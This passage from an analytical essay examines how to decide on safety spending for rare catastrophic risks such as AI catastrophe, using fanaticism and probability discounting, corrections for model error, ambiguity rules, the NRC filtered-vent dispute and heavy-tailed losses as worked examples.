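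That answer is harder to apply when the risk is spread across many people. In one of Kosonen's examples, someone at a celebration fires a gun into the air above a crowd. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person has a negligible chance of being hit. If each ignores that chance, they should all be glad of the shot, even though the bullet will very probably hit someone.

Finally, people who ignore small probabilities can end up paying for nothing. A *money pump* is a series of trades in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free, and *Money-Pump Arguments* explains how philosophers use these to test rules of rational choice. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who discount small probabilities are vulnerable to them. A simple case with Buffon's threshold goes like this:

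1. You hold a ticket that pays $100 if a first draw succeeds, which has a 1 in 10 chance.
2. If the draw succeeds, a dealer will offer to swap your $100 for a 1 in 5,000 chance of $10 million. That chance is above your threshold and worth $2,000 on average, so you know you will accept.
3. Before the first draw, your overall chance of the $10 million is only 1 in 50,000. You ignore it, so the swap looks like giving away $100 for nothing.
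4. You therefore pay the dealer $1 to cancel the offer. You could have kept the $100 ticket for free by refusing the swap.

You could avoid this by making a plan in advance and sticking to it, even if you later prefer to change it. Few companies will meet such a dealer anyway. But the example shows that someone with a threshold can value the same gamble at nothing on Monday and at $2,000 on Tuesday, when all they have learned in between is that an earlier stage turned out in a way they already knew was possible.

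### The cost of rejecting fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are dying and that God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a 99.9% probability. Then he offers 100 years at about 99.8%, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by only a thousandth, so each seems well worth it. After 50,000 trades, your chance of living another day is less than 1 in 10²¹.

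If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements must leave you better off, then the last ticket is better than the first and fanaticism is true. One way to avoid this conclusion is to refuse a trade somewhere, even though the extra risk is tiny and the reward could be as large as you like. Beckstead and Thomas call this *timidity*. The only other way is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

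Wilkinson admits that many people will find timidity less absurd than fanaticism. The stronger objection, which Kosonen explains with a distant planet, is that timid people must let events they can't affect change their decisions:

1. You can choose More, a fair chance of creating many happy lives, or Less, a far smaller chance of creating a few. More is obviously better.
2. You then learn that on the distant planet, a few happy lives will exist in exactly the circumstances in which More would succeed.
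3. Across both planets, Less now gives a slightly higher chance that at least a few happy lives exist. More gives a slightly lower chance of a much larger number.
4. This is the kind of trade that a timid person sometimes refuses. So the timid person could switch from More to Less because of a planet that neither choice affects.

This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't prove fanaticism. Kosonen points out that the principle of ignoring uncertainty about faraway places itself leads to contradictions if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. But this result requires the principle only in ordinary cases, where it is hard to give up.

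Fanaticism would also be a poor basis for a safety budget. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint, arguing from plausible facts about humanity's long future and an infinitesimal chance that everyday actions will affect it. A company that funded AI safety for fanatical reasons would have to move the money whenever somebody described a larger possible disaster, however far-fetched.

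### Bounded utility and risk-weighting

Instead of ignoring small probabilities, we could limit how good or bad an outcome can be. If Pascal thought that no reward could be worth more than a million happy days to him, the mugger's best offer would be worth a ten-billionth of a day. A limit on how bad a disaster can be weakens the case for spending. Once a catastrophe is near the limit, making it a thousand times worse hardly changes the calculation. This could greatly reduce the weight of the future generations that extinction would prevent. It would not affect the memo's $100 billion loss unless the limit were very tight.

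Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can be, since another year of suffering doesn't seem less bad because many years came before it. Such a limit can also encourage reckless choices, because someone who faces a near-certain disaster close to the limit has little reason to avoid a gamble that might make the disaster vastly worse.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that pushes the other way. In her *risk-weighted* version of expected utility, people may give extra weight to the worst outcomes without exaggerating how bad or how likely those outcomes are. When there are only two possible outcomes, the formula is:

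*value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better one) × (better outcome − worse outcome)*

The function *r* describes the person's attitude to risk. If *r(p) = p*, the person follows ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use *r(p) = p²*. In the example memo, the company has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the disaster, and squaring that gives about 99.8%, so the disaster counts as if its probability were 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The programme's benefit doubles to $40 million, and its break-even probability falls from 1% to about 0.5%. The memo's advice against the programme still holds, but by a smaller margin.

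The result reverses if the company is cautious about the *difference its money makes* instead of about the disaster. The programme has a 0.02% chance of preventing a $100 billion loss and otherwise achieves nothing. A cautious spender hates to waste money, so it squares the 0.02% and values that chance at only $4,000. The first calculation makes more sense for a disaster that would mostly harm other people, because the victims care whether the disaster happens, not whether this company's money prevented it.

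However, risk-weighting doesn't solve Pascal's problem. Beckstead and Thomas show that it still leads to fanaticism unless utility has an upper limit, because a large enough prize can make up for any weight above zero.

### Is AI risk too small to count?

AISafety.info's *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* says that people who worry about AI mostly argue that disaster is plausible, or even likely, not that we should overlook a tiny probability because the stakes are enormous. A critic who has good reason to think disaster extremely improbable should defend that reason, since the objection would depend entirely on it.

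The forecasts support this reply. Estimates of AI catastrophe typically run from about 0.1% to 10%, so even the low end is ten times Buffon's threshold and 2 trillion times Monton's. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 falls below Buffon's threshold if it is expressed as a yearly risk (about 1 in 20,000), but the total risk by 2100 is the same. The quarter of superforecasters who gave almost zero may have had a negligible chance in mind, but they are a minority even among superforecasters, who are the skeptics' best-known supporters.

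Ordinary safety work also deals with much smaller chances. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that a risk of at least 1 in a million should not be called Pascalian. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than 1 in a million flights. Pilots still train for it, and nobody considers that training a case of Pascal's mugging. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to reject work on humanity's long-term survival because of its small probabilities without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

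AI forecasters have no such record of failures to count, so their estimates may be poorly grounded. That is a different objection from saying that a known chance is too small to matter, and Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* treats the two as separate problems.

### Can one budget make a difference?

A critic can accept all of this and still object to a particular budget. The chance of catastrophe may be 1 in 1,000, but the money only matters if it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument. In the example memo, the programme has a 1 in 5,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and for smaller budgets the chance can be far lower.

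Kosonen uses an estimate from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They assume a 0.1% risk of an AI catastrophe over the next century and suppose that $1 billion of safety spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would then have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If every dollar were equally effective, a $1 million grant would have at least a 1 in 100 million chance.

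| Event | Chance | Above Buffon's threshold? | Above Condorcet's? | Above Monton's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo's disaster happens within five years | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The memo's programme prevents it | 1 in 5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $1 billion of safety spending prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A $1 million grant prevents a catastrophe | 1 in 100 million | No | No | Yes |

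Even Buffon's threshold doesn't rule out the memo's programme, which fails because it costs too much. The smaller grant is a problem for anyone who accepts either of the two older thresholds or a threshold of 1 in a million.

But not every kind of discounting supports the objection. Under tail discounting, a planner asks whether the catastrophe is likely enough to count. With Buffon's threshold, the memo's disaster counts as 0.09% without the programme and 0.07% with it, so the full reduction of 0.02 percentage points still counts. A much smaller reduction would also count in full. The critic needs a rule that compares each option with doing nothing and ignores the cases in which the money makes a difference if those cases are too unlikely.

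That rule can favour the worse of two options. In an example adapted from Kosonen, a planner ignores chances of 2% or less, and humanity will last a billion years if nobody acts. One space programme gives a 3% chance of lasting two billion years and a 2% chance of lasting five billion. A second programme costs the same but gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. The first is clearly better, because both give a 5% chance of at least two billion years and the first gives a higher chance of five billion. The planner ignores the chance of five billion years in both cases, compares 3% with 4%, and picks the second.

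The usual reply to the objection is that people should judge small contributions to a shared effort together. Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of hitting it. If enough of them fire, one will probably succeed. If every operator ignores the tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. Kosonen concludes that people who discount small probabilities must ask whether the whole group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Otherwise, their own rule leads them to a disaster they could probably have prevented.

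The reply works only if the separate chances add up. Kosonen notes that if an enormous number of people met Pascal's mugger and all paid, their combined chance of a reward would still be tiny, because every reward depends on whether the same man has magical powers. AI safety grants can have the same problem. If a research method has a 1 in a million chance of ever working, the chance that any of a thousand laboratories succeeds with it is still at most 1 in a million. Grants for a thousand different methods, or for security work that blocks different kinds of attack, are much more like the asteroid defences.

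Judging contributions together can also make an unnecessary one look valuable, because the total benefit shows whether the whole effort is worthwhile, not whether adding to it is. Suppose that 10 million people vote, that the better party would benefit each citizen by $100, and that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. The total benefit is $1 billion, so the vote is worth $100 to society. In a landslide, the total is still $1 billion, but one more vote is worth almost nothing. Similarly, an extra dose of vaccine does a lot to protect other people when coverage is close to the level that stops an outbreak, but much less when nearly everyone is already immune.

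Someone who uses expected value doesn't need to consider the group, because the calculation already counts the small contribution of each vote or grant. People who discount small probabilities do need to consider it, so their decisions depend on who else faces the same choice. On Kosonen's account, an operator should fire if there are many asteroid defence systems but not if there is only one, even though that shot has the same chance of hitting the asteroid. They also have to decide whom to include in the group. If they include only people alive today, each generation may be free to ignore its small share of a danger that lasts for centuries.

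A grant's low chance of making a difference is a good reason to compare its cost with its expected benefit, rather than reject it outright. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a $1 million grant that lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million saves about three American lives on average. That is roughly $300,000 per life, far below the $10 million that US agencies are willing to pay to save one. Counting only American lives, the grant would be worth its cost even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only 1 in 3 billion.

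## What follows if the estimate itself may be wrong?

A low probability estimate depends on reasoning that may contain a mistake, in which case the risk could be far higher than the estimate. Suppose the risk in the example memo would be 5% if the memo's reasoning were unsound. The company should then fund the programme if it thinks there is more than about an 18% chance that the reasoning is unsound. Nobody can measure either figure. Some decision rules need less information, but they can become very expensive when a company applies them to every risk it faces.

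### Adding the chance of a mistake

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what you should believe after reading a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their answer is a higher number, because the report's figure holds only if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

*chance of catastrophe = (estimate × chance the reasoning is sound) + (risk if it is unsound × chance it is unsound)*

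Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the chance of catastrophe would be only 1 in 1,000. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the experts made a mistake, so lowering their estimate to one in a trillion would hardly change the total.

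The correction is large only for very low estimates. As Ord and colleagues note, the same doubt might move a 10% risk to 10.001%.

An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the calculations, the model or the background theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The tenfold undercount in Jones's calculation is a similar slip. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay keeps it warm. A forecast of AI catastrophe is probably most vulnerable to errors in the background theory, like Kelvin's, since nobody has a tested theory of how systems more capable than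 people will behave.

Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though a mistake can kill a patient. These are loose comparisons, but they make a one-in-a-billion chance of serious error look far too low.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

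Ord and colleagues tested their argument on the fear that particle colliders might destroy the planet. One worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in the United States, was that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its main evidence was that stars have survived even though cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe.

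That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. That is more than a million times the risk the physicists reported, although an error wouldn't necessarily mean the collider was dangerous.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. An important mistake in an expert safety case had gone unnoticed for years, but correcting it revealed no danger.

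For the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, the worry was black holes. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments for its safety, each of which covers the case where the previous one fails:

1. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once.
2. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays create, and it has survived them.
3. If they are both stable and neutral, they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

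Ord and colleagues admired this but thought it was not enough. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the physics, and 6.5 billion lives are at stake, then the risk from a flawed argument must stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had argued for a figure that low. CERN ran the collider anyway, and no disaster followed. We would expect that even if the risk had been one in a million, so it doesn't show who was right.

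According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano later spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a billion and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a billion. The total chance of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸, and the 10⁻⁴⁰ makes no practical difference to it.

### The example memo with doubt added

The memo's author puts the chance of the $100 billion event at 0.1%. Suppose the risk would be 5% if the author's reasoning is unsound, and that there is a 10% chance of this:

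- if the reasoning is sound: 90% × 0.1% = 0.09%
- if it is unsound: 10% × 5% = 0.5%
- total: 0.59%

The programme's expected benefit rises from $20 million to $118 million, which is still less than its $200 million cost. If the chance that the estimate is unsound is 20%, the total probability becomes 1.08%, just above the 1% needed to break even, and the expected benefit is $216 million. The programme breaks even when the chance of unsoundness is about 18%.

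An 18% chance of a serious flaw would be very high for a careful argument in physics. For a five-year forecast about AI, a chance in the tens of percent seems reasonable, given how far forecasters underestimated AI's progress. But the 5% must be an average over all the ways the reasoning could be wrong, and many errors would barely change the estimate. If four errors in five would leave the risk at 0.1%, the fifth would have to raise it to almost 25% for the average to be 5%.

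The company could reduce its doubt by asking a second team to estimate the risk independently. If each team has a 20% chance of unsound reasoning and both arrive at 0.1%, there is roughly a 4% chance that both are unsound, and the total estimated risk falls from 1.08% to 0.30%. The memo's advice against the programme would then still hold. A second team that started from the same forecasts would help much less, because it would probably repeat the same mistakes.

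### Are the new figures just guesses?

The 5% and the 10% are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their models, but they argue that no model can be used to estimate how likely it is to be wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were. A forecaster who allows for such errors therefore has to guess.

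Ord and colleagues largely concede this. They say that we have very little idea of the risk if the collider's safety case is flawed, so they work backwards and ask what the unknown figures would have to be for the decision to be right. A budget officer can do the same with the memo:

| Risk if the memo's reasoning is unsound | Chance of unsoundness at which the programme breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
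| 2% | 47% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 4% |

Someone who thinks the risk would be at most 1% even if the memo is wrong can reject the programme without worrying about model error. Someone who thinks it could average 25% needs to be at least 96% sure of the memo's reasoning before rejecting it. The table shows that they disagree about how high the risk would be if the memo is wrong, but it doesn't show who is right.

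A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than 0.1%. But the risk can't be lower than zero, so a 10% chance that the estimate is unsound could reduce it only to 0.09%. Errors in the other direction could raise it by much more.

Double counting is a more practical problem. If the 0.1% is a forecaster's overall judgment, it may already allow for error, and adding a second allowance would exaggerate the risk. The correction is meant for a figure that comes from one specific argument or model, so the memo's author needs to find out which kind of number the 0.1% is.

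Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and that we should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

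Refusing to use rough numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. A company that leaves the programme out of its budget because the risk is unknowable makes the same decision as one that puts the risk at zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities.

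### Does a wide spread of estimates make low risk more likely?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Bates argues that the risk of an AI catastrophe is probably below 3%.

Bates used a model in which six steps must all happen before an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers together. The result was below 3% in about half of the simulations.

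This happens because a high answer can't offset a low one. If four steps are at 60%, one is at 10% and the last is certain, the product is about 1.3%. Most combinations contain at least one fairly low answer, but a few contain none, and the risk was 50% or more in about 5% of the simulations.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which gives the rare dangerous worlds less weight than their probability warrants. Expected loss depends on the simple average of the simulations, which stays around 15%. The same difference affects the memo's conclusion. If there is a 20% chance that the memo's reasoning is unsound, there is an 80% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. A company that used the geometric mean, 0.22%, would reject the programme, even though the programme pays for itself at the simple average of 1.08%.

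Bates may therefore be right that a low-risk world is more likely than not, but that isn't a reason to spend nothing on safety. Bates doesn't claim it is, and says most safety measures that were worth their cost before the analysis still are. Bates also warns that the method breaks down if the steps are correlated. They probably are, since an AI that is hard to align may also be hard to contain.

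### Three rules for deciding without an agreed probability

Economists call a situation *ambiguous* when people don't know which probability is right. Suppose the memo's readers agree only that the true risk is either 0.1% or 5%. The total cost of each choice, including the expected loss from the event, is then:

| | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fund the programme | $280 million | $4.2 billion |
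| Don't fund it | $100 million | $5 billion |
| Regret if the company funds it | $180 million | $0 |
| Regret if it doesn't | $0 | $800 million |

**Averaging** means using a weighted average of the probabilities, as Ord and colleagues do. With this method, the company should fund the programme if it gives the 5% figure a weight above 18%. Averaging uses all the available information, but someone has to choose the weights.

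Another approach is to plan for the **worst plausible probability**. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out the standard theory of this rule in 1989. The company works out the expected result of each choice under every probability it considers plausible, then picks the choice whose worst expected result is least bad. Here the worst expected results are $4.2 billion and $5 billion, and the company funds the programme. It doesn't have to weight the probabilities, but it does have to decide which ones are plausible.

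Under **least maximum regret**, the company compares each choice with what it would have done had it known the true risk. If it funds the programme and the risk is 0.1%, it wastes $180 million. If it doesn't and the risk is 5%, it misses a net benefit of $800 million. It therefore funds the programme to avoid the larger regret. Gan uses this rule to choose how a regulator should divide a lab's computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan finds that committing early does little harm unless safety work also makes AI more capable.

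If the company can scale the programme down, and half the money buys half the protection, the best choice under the regret rule is to fund 82% of it. That limits the regret to about $147 million, whichever figure is right.

The rules differ in how high the upper figure must be before the company spends the money:

| Rule | Upper figure at which the company starts to fund the programme |
|---|---|
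| Worst plausible probability | 1% |
| Least maximum regret | 1.9% |
| Averaging, with 20% weight on the upper figure | 4.6% |
| Averaging, with 10% weight on the upper figure | 9.1% |

Whoever supplies the upper figure has a lot of influence under the worst-case and regret rules. A consultant who persuaded the board that 3% was plausible, without saying how plausible, would get the programme funded under both.

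### What if the company applies the rule to every risk?

One $200 million programme might be affordable insurance, but a government could have a hundred memos about separate hazards, each with the same cost, 0.1% estimate and upper figure of 5%.

If the government plans for the worst plausible probability, it funds all hundred programmes for $20 billion. If ten of the hazards have a 5% risk, the programmes are worth $11.8 billion, so the government loses $8.2 billion in expectation. If all the low estimates are right, it loses $18 billion.

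Averaging would avoid that loss if the government knew that about one low estimate in ten is badly wrong. It would then fund nothing, which is the better choice when it can't tell which ten hazards are dangerous, although those ten would go unaddressed. The decision is also very sensitive to the weight given to the chance that an estimate is wrong. If the government thought that twenty of the estimates were wrong, it would spend the full $20 billion and expect $21.6 billion in benefits.

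The regret rule gives different answers depending on whether the government considers the memos separately or together. If it considers them separately, it funds every programme for the same reason that it funds one. If it considers them together and knows that at most ten of the estimates are wrong, it should fund nothing, because funding everything could waste $18 billion, while funding nothing could forgo at most $8 billion. Applying a cautious rule to each of a hundred memos can therefore be a poor policy even if the rule looks sensible for one, because it guards against an error in every estimate.

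Worst-case planning can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. Delaying AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. People will favor or oppose a delay depending on which of these dangers they use the worst plausible figure for. A planner who considers both worst cases has to compare two speculative disasters, and the answer may depend on which one someone has described as larger.

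### Who has to defend their number?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates this unreliable shouldn't lead governments to restrict AI development. Their main reason is legitimacy. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricts the open release of AI models, it owes the people and companies who lose by it a better explanation than a forecaster's hunch.

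That is why, in a footnote, they put the burden of proof on people who cite high estimates. They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone argued for restrictions because the risk was low.

A reader replied in the comments that uncertainty about the risk can support either side. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and it's hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if it is high.

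The reply works well against their prediction about restrictions, but less well against the argument about legitimacy, which depends on who is coercing whom. But a company can't use that argument to justify avoiding safety spending, because paying for better security out of its own budget doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

Ord and colleagues thought that the people who wanted to run the collider should first show that the remaining doubt was small enough, since everyone on Earth would bear the loss if the collider caused a disaster. An AI company can object to rules that restrict it without good evidence, but it is also exposing other people to a risk, and they can reasonably ask it to defend its low estimate.

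### The dispute over filtered vents

Some protection is worth buying at any probability within the disputed range. The $10 million measure from the first section breaks even at 0.05%, so people who put the probability at 0.1% and people who put it at 5% can both support it. Decisions are harder for measures that break even inside the range or just above it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide on two such measures after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

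The operators at Fukushima had trouble venting the containments, the sealed structures around the reactors. Pressure built up, and hydrogen explosions destroyed three reactor buildings. The United States had 31 reactors with similar containments, and in 2012 the NRC ordered their owners to install more reliable vents to help prevent the core from melting. The NRC judged the vents necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, and it isn't allowed to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires.

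That left two questions: whether the vents should also work after a core had melted, and whether they should have filters to trap radioactive material. The staff had to weigh the costs of both. These are the sums per reactor from the NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, with the break-even points worked out from them:

| | Vents that work after a meltdown | The same vents with filters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
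| Benefit at the best estimate of accident frequency | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Benefit if accidents are ten times as frequent | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |
| Break-even frequency | 2.6 times the best estimate | 12 times the best estimate |

The best estimate was one such accident in 50,000 years of operating a reactor. For 31 reactors with an average of 25 years left on their licences, that is about a 1.5% chance of at least one accident. Even at ten times that frequency, roughly the top of the staff's uncertainty range, filters still lost $2.7 million per reactor. They would about break even if the NRC also doubled the value it put on avoiding radiation, as it was considering.

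The staff recommended filters anyway, largely because of *defence in depth*, the principle of using several layers of protection so that each one still helps if the estimates for the others are wrong. A nuclear plant has measures to prevent a meltdown, to contain the radioactive material if one happens, and to evacuate people if it escapes. The NRC had accepted containments that would probably fail in a meltdown, partly on the low-probability argument that meltdowns were very unlikely. At Fukushima, the cores melted and the containments failed. The staff also noted that most countries with these containments had installed filters or planned to.

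In March 2013 the commissioners overruled the staff on filters. They required vents that would work after a meltdown, and the NRC announced that it would study filtering further and produce a final rule by March 2017. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) called the unfiltered vents a cost-justified improvement, with defence in depth as one of its main reasons, although the best estimate put their costs $1.25 million per reactor above their benefits. The commissioners were evidently willing to let that principle outweigh a small shortfall, but not the $14.8 million shortfall for filters.

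Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret gives the same result over the staff's range. Installing the unfiltered vents needlessly would waste $1.25 million per reactor, while leaving them out could forgo a net benefit of $5.7 million. Filters cost more than their benefits are worth at both ends of the range. They were even harder to justify once the NRC had decided on the vents, because adding a filter cost about $14 million more and brought less than $0.6 million in extra benefits. Accidents would have to be 25 times as frequent as the best estimate for those benefits to cover the cost.

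These calculations use a fixed estimate of the damage from an accident, but the damage was just as uncertain as the frequency. In a pessimistic simulation, a large release caused $33 billion of economic damage. This raised the property damage that a filter would be expected to avoid from $0.6 million to $11.6 million per reactor, with the accident frequency unchanged. The cost of the equipment was also disputed, and Power Magazine reported estimates of $30 million or more.

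Commissioner Kristine Svinicki argued in 2012 that so many things must go wrong before a filter is needed that no US reactor would ever need one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that exactly the same things must go wrong before a vent is needed, and that she had voted for vents. This is a fair reply to the 2013 decision, which required vents for use after a meltdown. It isn't quite right about the 2012 vents, which were meant to be useful before the core melted, whereas a filter is mainly useful afterwards. A long chain of failures is also less reassuring if one event can cause several of them, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

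Defence in depth can justify adding a layer before anyone agrees on the probability, but it doesn't determine how much the layer is worth. The commissioners and their staff both accepted the principle and still disagreed about a $15 million filter. Markey's office (2015) reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 in August 2015 against even asking for public comment on whether to require filters.

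## How do rare but enormous losses change the calculation?

The example memo assumes that the event costs $100 billion on average. If rare, enormous losses make up most of that average, a typical event could cost less than $20 billion. A planner who budgets for the typical event would then reject programmes that are worth their cost. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected harm can even be infinite, in which case cost-benefit analysis gives no usable answer. His critics have good replies, but the average can still depend heavily on the largest loss a planner will consider. Losses from cyberattacks often seem to follow this pattern, but nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI do.

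### Typical losses and average losses

With ordinary losses, such as repair bills for dented cars, the largest bill in a thousand hardly changes the average. Losses are *heavy-tailed* when rare, extremely large cases dominate the average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of what three disasters cost the United States: tens of billions of dollars for the 2024 CrowdStrike software outage, about $150 billion for the 9/11 attacks and about $20 trillion for Covid-19. The average of the three is nearly $7 trillion, and Covid-19 accounts for more than 99% of it.

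A common model for such losses is the Pareto distribution:

*chance that the loss exceeds x = (minimum loss ÷ x)^exponent*

A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. Suppose the memo's event costs at least $10 billion and the exponent is 10/9, so that doubling any loss above that minimum cuts the chance of exceeding it by slightly more than half. The average loss is then the memo's $100 billion, but half of the events cost less than $19 billion. The table compares this with an ordinary (exponential) distribution that has the same minimum and average.

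| | Heavy-tailed loss | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Median | $19 billion | $72 billion |
| Chance that an event costs over $1 trillion | 1 in 167 | 1 in 60,000 |
| Share of the average that comes from losses over $1 trillion | 60% | 0.02% |

If the memo's author asked colleagues what a typical bad case would cost and used $19 billion as the loss, the programme's calculated break-even probability would rise from 1% to 5.4%. At the memo's own estimate of 0.1%, this mistake wouldn't change the decision, because the programme costs too much either way. If the probability were 2%, however, the programme would be worth $400 million, twice its cost, but the author would value it at only $75 million.

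Past losses are a poor guide to this kind of average. In a record of ten such events, there is a 45% chance that none cost more than $100 billion, in which case the recorded average would be around $24 billion. Even in a record of a hundred events, there is a 55% chance that none cost more than $1 trillion, in which case the recorded average would be around $40 billion. Most records therefore understate the danger, while the few that include a giant loss greatly overstate it.

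### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In the memo's Pareto distribution, the average is at least finite. Weitzman was concerned with cases where it isn't. His "dismal theorem", which he set out in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that shocks to future living standards follow a bell curve whose width economists know. The worst shocks are then so improbable that they add little to the expected harm.
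2. In practice, economists have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for all the widths that the data can't rule out, the curve has a fatter tail, and the chance of an extreme shock falls much more slowly as the shock gets larger.
3. An extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a standard economic formula, people left with a tenth of their consumption value it 100 times as much, and people left with a hundredth value it 10,000 times as much. In this formula, the value has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero.
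4. For ever larger shocks, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of a dollar delivered safely to the future is therefore infinite, and more data doesn't change this unless the amount of data is infinite too.

Taken literally, this means people today should give up nearly everything to protect a little future consumption. Weitzman didn't recommend that. He avoided an infinite answer by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor, which he derived from how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value that at 100 times a year's consumption, the floor is 1% of today's living standard, and at 1,000 times it is 0.1%. The answer is then finite, but it depends on a valuation nobody knows, and it grows without limit as that valuation rises.

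### How Nordhaus and Pindyck replied

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, objects to the third step. Losing all consumption usually means death, which is extremely but not infinitely bad. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising once consumption falls low enough, the expected harm is finite however fat the tail is.

Pindyck also shows that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He compares two distributions for global warming by the end of the century, both of which give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 1.7% under the fat-tailed distribution and 0.0045% under the thin-tailed one. But the thin-tailed distribution gives a higher chance of 2°C or 3°C. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at 5°C of warming, his formulas make prevention about 30% more valuable under the thin-tailed distribution. If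 it keeps rising until 15°C, prevention is about 30% more valuable under the fat-tailed one.

The theorem's formula implies, for example, that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of it hitting the Earth were one in a number written as 1 followed by a million zeros (Nordhaus, 2010, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*). Nobody would pay that, and philosophers make the same complaint about fanaticism.

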